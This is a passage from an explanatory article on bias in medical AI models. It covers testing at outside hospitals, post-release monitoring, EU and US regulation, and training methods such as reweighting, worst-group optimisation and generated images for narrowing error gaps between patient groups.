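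Combining small studies would help, but researchers often measure different things. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* lists chest X-ray studies whose results could not be put on a common scale, because some reported gaps in different kinds of error and others reported only overall accuracy.

### Testing in another place

A test set from the same source as the training data shares its gaps and shortcuts, even if someone carefully divides the test set into groups. Testing a medical system at another hospital can reveal these problems, as it did when Zech and colleagues tested a neural network for detecting pneumonia in Indiana.

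Equipment alone can change how well a system performs. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the documents supplied with products approved in Japan. One program for finding lung nodules detected 65% of them on scanners made by GE and 69% on scanners made by Canon, and false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 between manufacturers. The documents for only three products reported such differences, and none gave results for individual hospitals.

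Success at one outside hospital is limited evidence that a program will work at the next. By the same formula used for test cases, a program that works well at five randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 45% of all hospitals. Hospitals that volunteer for research are not a random sample, and they often have newer equipment and more specialists. A hospital that plans to buy the program therefore learns most by testing it on its own recent patients.

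An outside test also misses any shortcut that works in both places, such as relying on chest drains. Outside data lose their value as a test if developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on them, because they are then development data.

### Measuring after release

Patients, equipment and diseases change after a system goes into use, so a good result before release can go out of date. The easiest way to monitor for such changes is to track the inputs and outputs, for example the patients' ages, the type of scanner and the share of images that the program flags. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It can show that a hospital has started to see different patients, but not that the right answers have changed while the inputs look the same. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs can run alongside it, but they have the weaknesses described earlier.

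Measuring a program's errors requires correct answers, and in medicine doctors often learn these only for the patients the program flagged. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and further tests confirm that 60 of them are ill. Nobody tests the other 900, so nobody knows how many ill patients the program missed. The hospital could give the same tests to 100 of them chosen at random. If all 100 are healthy, up to 3% of the 900, or 27 people, could still be ill. The program would then have found between 69% and 100% of the ill patients. Narrowing that range takes a larger sample, which costs money and gives healthy people tests they don't need.

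### What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act requires several of these checks for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, training and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for gaps in the data, work out how to address them, and take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system.

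These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

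A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission can also limit these duties for some regulated products where the product's own safety law gives equal protection.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no minimum number of cases and no maximum gap in error rates between groups. A single number would suit few systems, because the amount of training data a group needs depends on how much it differs from the others. But the requirement will mean little until standards or courts define it, and a developer could satisfy a loose reading with a table of how many patients each group has. Test results for each group, with margins of error, would be much better evidence.

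In the United States, the main document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a medical device that uses AI. According to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, submissions should include evidence of performance and a plan for managing risks, and the draft stresses the need to reduce bias. The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users.

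The guidance is not binding, even once final. Manufacturers must still convince the FDA that a device is safe and effective, so the agency's reviewers can ask for better data in a particular case. However, Walston and colleagues point out that approval in the US or the EU shows that a product works for its intended use in general, not that it works for each group of patients.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI device approved in advance, which could include retraining on new data. The FDA is still developing other parts of its policy. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI and monitor them after release (FDA, 2026), and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next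 year*, reports that AI is among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

### The need for sensitive data

Measuring errors by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity. Many people have good reasons not to want a company or a public body to hold that information, because others could steal it or use it to discriminate against them. EU data-protection law treats ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories and generally forbids their use without a specific justification.

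The 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act adds Article 4a, which already applies. It lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Developers must restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why they were needed, and delete them when the bias is corrected or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. The permission also covers other AI systems and organisations that use AI, but the amendment does not require them to run such checks. In January 2026, the EU's data-protection bodies had asked for a strict necessity requirement and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports.

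This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it leaves practical problems. Deleting the data after a correction makes it harder to check a year later whether the gap has come back. The ban on sharing could also hinder independent auditors. And permission to use data does not help if nobody has collected them, or if patients decline to state their ethnicity.

Privacy explains only part of the missing evidence. Age and sex are not special categories, yet of the 366 radiology studies that recorded how many patients were men and women, only 59 gave separate results for each.

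When local records don't include ethnicity, Walston and colleagues suggest also testing the program on a separate benchmark data set that does, with enough people from each ethnic group. The data can come from volunteers who agree to this use, so a hospital doesn't need to ask every patient. This test can reveal a gap in the program itself, but not one that comes from the hospital's own equipment or patients.

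## Repairing a narrow data set

A builder who finds a gap can change how training uses the examples already in the data set, or add new ones. The first option is cheaper, but it works only if the data set contains at least some cases of the kind that goes wrong. (A builder can also put the missing rule into the network's design, as weight sharing does for copying digits, or have the system abstain on unfamiliar cases.)

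### Giving rare examples more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by how much more common that kind of case is in use than in training:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{use}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A case that is half as common in training as in use counts double, so the weighted average estimates the loss in use.

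Suppose a group makes up 5% of 1,000 training examples and 50% of the cases in use. Each of its 50 examples gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each of the other 950 gets 0.50/0.95 = 0.53, so the two groups count equally. In the earlier model, which consists of a single number, the best value is 0 for the larger group and 10 for the smaller one. With these weights, training settles on 5, the same value as with balanced data, instead of 0.5. Both groups then have a loss of 25, so the average loss in use falls from 45.25 to 25.

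The weights add no information. The smaller group still has only 50 examples, and one wrong label among them now does as much harm as ten did before. Statisticians express the lost precision as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 190, so the 1,000 weighted examples are roughly as informative as 190 examples drawn from the cases the system handles in use.

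If a kind of case never occurs in training, p<sub>train</sub> is zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose the copying network trains only on even numbers and is then tested on odd and even numbers equally often. Every even number gets a weight of 0.5, which halves the whole loss without moving its minimum. Odd numbers would need a weight of 0.5/0, and the training set contains none to weight. Weighting the even numbers differently would not help either, because they all end in 0.

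Reweighting can fail even when the rare cases are present. A large network may fit every training example, and if the loss on each one is zero, the weighted average is zero however the examples are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Byrd and Lipton, who found that weighting had little effect on neural networks without regularisation. Regularisation here means anything that keeps a network from fitting its training set perfectly, such as penalising large parameters or stopping training early.

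### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{g}\;\hat{R}_g(w)$$

The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so the weights depend on how difficult a group is as well as how rare it is. In the one-number model, suppose the smaller group's labels are so noisy that its loss is always 20 higher than before. Equal weights still give the value 5, with losses of 25 and 45. Worst-group training gives 6, where both losses are 36. The worst loss falls by 9, while the average of the two rises by 1.

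This method needs a group label on every training example, but not on the cases the system handles in use, so the builder must know in advance which groups matter. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on the Waterbirds pictures and two other data sets. One has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, which a model must sort by whether the hair is blond or dark. Only 1,387 show blond men. The other has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the model can use them as a shortcut.

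The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | Waterbirds | Celebrities | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 66.4% (82.8%) |
| Equal weight for each group | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 64.8% (81.2%) |
| Worst group | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Weighting the groups equally slightly lowered the worst result on the sentence pairs, apparently because it emphasized the rarest group so much that results for other groups fell.

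The gains from worst-group training depended on strong regularisation. With the usual settings, the networks fitted almost every training example in every group, so even the worst group's training loss was already close to zero. Accuracy on the worst group of celebrity photos was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-group training. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 1,000 times as strong, which raised this accuracy to 86.7% for worst-group training but lowered it to 37.8% for ordinary training. A network under such a penalty can't memorise every example, and ordinary training gives up accuracy on the rare cases.

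### Retraining only the last layer

Networks trained on Waterbirds had learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer, which combines information about the bird and the background, gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. They left the other layers unchanged.

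The small set came from held-out data and contained every example of the rarest group and an equal number from each of the other groups. Reusing training examples worked less well, presumably because the network had already memorised the exceptions among them.

Training a new last layer on a small, balanced held-out set raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on the celebrity pictures and from 65.9% to 74.7% on the sentence pairs. That is about as good as worst-group training on the pictures and three points worse on the sentences. Only the held-out data need group labels. Training the new layer on 1.2 million pictures takes minutes on a single graphics processor once the other layers have processed them. A builder who has a small balanced set should probably try this method first.

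A new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers supply. When the digit in every training picture predicted the vehicle below it, a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues also used pictures with altered textures to make an ImageNet classifier rely less on texture and more on shape. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network went by shape 21% of the time. A new last layer raised this to 34%, and training a whole network on the altered pictures raised it to 81%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76% to 65% with the new last layer and to 60% with the fully trained network.

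### Collecting the missing cases

Adding new data can fill gaps that reweighting existing data cannot, and the first few examples often help most. In the Waterbirds experiments, raising the share of mismatched backgrounds from zero to 5% improved results for the worst-performing combination of bird and background about twice as much as raising it from 5% to 50%. Further training on some of the Stanford images, which are real skin photographs, closed DeepDerm's performance gap between light and dark skin.

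It matters a great deal which group a builder collects more examples from. In the earlier example, with 950 training cases from one group and 50 from the other, the typical errors were 0.16 and 0.71. Adding 150 examples from the smaller group would halve its error to 0.35, while adding 150 from the larger group would only cut that group's error to 0.15.

A data set may need more examples from some groups than from others. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compares two skin-cancer models, one trained on images of lighter skin and the other on the same number of images of darker skin. The model for darker skin still did worse. The study was small, but its result fits similar evidence from brain scans and faces.

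Collecting pictures of people with their consent is expensive. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full cost figures for FHIBE, a set of pictures that Sony AI built to test computer vision systems for unequal errors. The company bought 28,703 pictures for nearly $308,500 and kept 10,318 of them, showing 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. That is about $30 for each picture kept, or $74 with the fixed costs of checking, legal advice and a data platform. The $74 excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

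At $30 each, 10,000 pictures to fill a particular gap would cost $300,000, which a large company can afford, but ten billion would cost $300 billion. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data this way on the scale needed for training is an unsolved problem.

The people in FHIBE can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace withdrawn pictures as far as possible. Withdrawals are manageable for a test set but harder to handle for a training set, because deleting a picture does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Consent also doesn't guarantee variety. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models did better on these pictures than on ones from the web.

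A builder should find out why a model makes more errors on a group before paying for more pictures of that group. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and traced the gap to those people's wider variety of hairstyles. Pictures of the same people with different hairstyles would address that cause more directly than pictures of more women.

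### Altered and generated examples

Augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples, such as rotated or recoloured pictures. It requires knowing how each change affects the right answer.

Adding copies of the even numbers with every digit moved one place to the right can repair the copying network's training data. Six, 00110, becomes three, 00011, and the correct output is still the same as the input. The shifted copies supply the missing odd numbers, so the ordinary, fully connected network can learn to copy the last digit. This method uses the same knowledge as weight sharing, that every digit is copied the same way. It doesn't suit a network that labels numbers odd or even, because a shifted six that kept its old label would train the network to label three as even.

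A builder can also train an image generator and use it to make images of rare cases. The best-known early work of this kind in medicine is *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024). The team trained diffusion models on real medical images and used them to generate new images with a chosen diagnosis and, in some tests, a chosen sex or hospital. They then trained classifiers on the real and generated images together.

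On chest X-rays from a different source, the average AUC rose by a relative 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. On tissue slides from a new hospital, adding generated images and altering colours improved accuracy by 48.5% over doing neither, but by only 3.2% over altering the colours of the real images alone. That much simpler method could therefore have achieved most of the gain.

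The largest gains were on skin disease, in a test where the training set had at most 100 labelled images of one sex. In an Australian collection, the share of dangerous conditions that the classifier found rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes shrank to less than a seventh of its original size. However, the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from that collection, where the sex that was rare in the training set was in the majority, so it had probably trained on many real images of that sex. This is good evidence for using unlabelled images, which are often cheap, but weak evidence that a generator can make up for images nobody has.

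A generator that learns only from the skewed data has the same gap as the classifier, because a missing case adds nothing to its loss either. It may still draw new combinations of familiar parts, as the models that learned shapes and colours did. But redness can be hard to see on very dark skin, so changing the skin colour in a picture of a rash on light skin is not enough. If the generator gets this wrong, the classifier learns from false pictures labelled as if they were accurate. Ktena and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that generated images cannot replace collecting real ones. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that image generators can under-represent darker skin and produce pictures of skin disease that are unreliable for diagnosis.

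Later papers on chest X-rays, including *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) and *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (2026), also report that generated images improve both fairness and performance. A builder judging such a method should compare it with simple alterations of the real images, as Ktena and colleagues did for tissue slides.

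### When one group's gain is another's loss

Critics object that equalising errors can make a system worse for people it already serves well. Tests by Sagawa and colleagues give this some support, since worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Those averages weight each group by its share of the training set, so they mostly reflect the common groups. If the rare cases are more common in use than in the training set, the same training could raise average accuracy in use.

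The objection is strongest when a correction helps nobody. Suppose a program finds 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women. Making it miss more men would close the gap without finding any more ill women. THIS Institute, a healthcare research institute at Cambridge, says that existing fairness methods often do little more than lower performance for the advantaged group. It recommends reporting the net benefit for each group, which counts the cases of illness a model finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. This seems better than reporting only the gap, because making a model worse for one group can't improve its score.

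Measuring only one gap between groups can also give a misleading impression of a correction. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope describes a pneumonia model that developers retrained to treat the sexes more equally. Its AUC stayed about the same, at 0.864, and the difference in false alarms between men and women shrank. But the share of ill patients it found rose more for men than for women, so that gap grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

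Some conflicts remain even with plenty of data. As in the earlier example of the faint shadow on an X-ray, a model with accurate probabilities and a single threshold will miss a larger share of the ill patients in a group where illness is rarer. Equalising the miss rates requires different thresholds for different groups or less accurate probabilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this conflict in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Among their models for recognising X-rays with no finding, those with smaller error gaps between groups tended to have larger gaps between groups in the accuracy of their probabilities.

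### A method that narrowed the gap without losing accuracy

Results for a rare group can improve without getting worse for the others. Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant loss for either sex when they trained on equal numbers of men and women. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for a new training method in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (August 2026) presented the work as a challenge to the idea that fairness reduces accuracy.

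The method works on models that match images with descriptions. For each training image, it calculates the margin, which is how much better the image matches the right description than the best wrong one. It then adds a penalty to the loss if the margins have different distributions in different groups:

$$\text{loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda \times \text{average over pairs of groups of } \mathrm{MMD}^2(A_g, A_h)$$

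A<sub>g</sub> and A<sub>h</sub> are the margins in two groups, MMD measures how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer needs to know each patient's group during training, but a hospital doesn't need this information to use the model.

Zhang and colleagues divided 10,015 images of skin lesions into six groups by age and sex. They did not examine skin tone. The gap in the table is the share of cancers found in the best group minus the share found in the worst.

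| Training method | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 points | 0.94 |
| Worst group | 46 points | 0.92 |
| Reweighting | 28 points | 0.97 |
| New method | 26 points | 0.97 |

The AUC rose, so improving fairness did not reduce accuracy on these images. But plain reweighting did almost as well. The test set had only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and 8 in men of that age, so one more missed cancer would change the result by about 8 points for the women or 12 for the men. With so few cases, a two-point difference between methods is not meaningful. The paper's counts of missed cancers also imply smaller gaps than the reported ones, about 28 points with ordinary training and 20 with the new method. Averaging over three training runs may explain part of the discrepancy.

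For glaucoma, an eye disease, the gap between groups fell from 41 points to 31. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be chance. The improved model still missed 521 of 721 cases, and for most of those patients, its poor overall detection is a bigger problem than the gap.

### Whether a correction survives a move

A model with equal error rates across patient groups can also lose that equality when used at another hospital. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four findings, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. With ordinary training, the rate at which the models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several correction methods closed this gap on new Boston images while keeping AUCs similar.

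The researchers then tested the models on five collections, from elsewhere in the United States and from Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere. Fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In 3 more, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to the gaps elsewhere.

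This can happen because moving a model to a new hospital may harm one group more than another. At Stanford, one model trained on the hospital's own X-rays wrongly cleared ill women and ill men about equally often. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap that no test at Stanford would have found.

The skin model from Zhang and colleagues did better in this respect. On about 12,000 images from a separate collection, its gap was 15 points, versus 23 with ordinary training. But its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.76, leaving it about level with ordinary training at 0.77. The paper gives no results on outside images for reweighting, so it is unclear whether that simpler method would also have kept its advantage.

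Yang and colleagues also tested ways to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital. Choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's age, sex or race worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. But removing that information is not always desirable. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer. The researchers suggest that developers may need some data from the new hospital, or extra data on particular groups, to keep the gaps small there.
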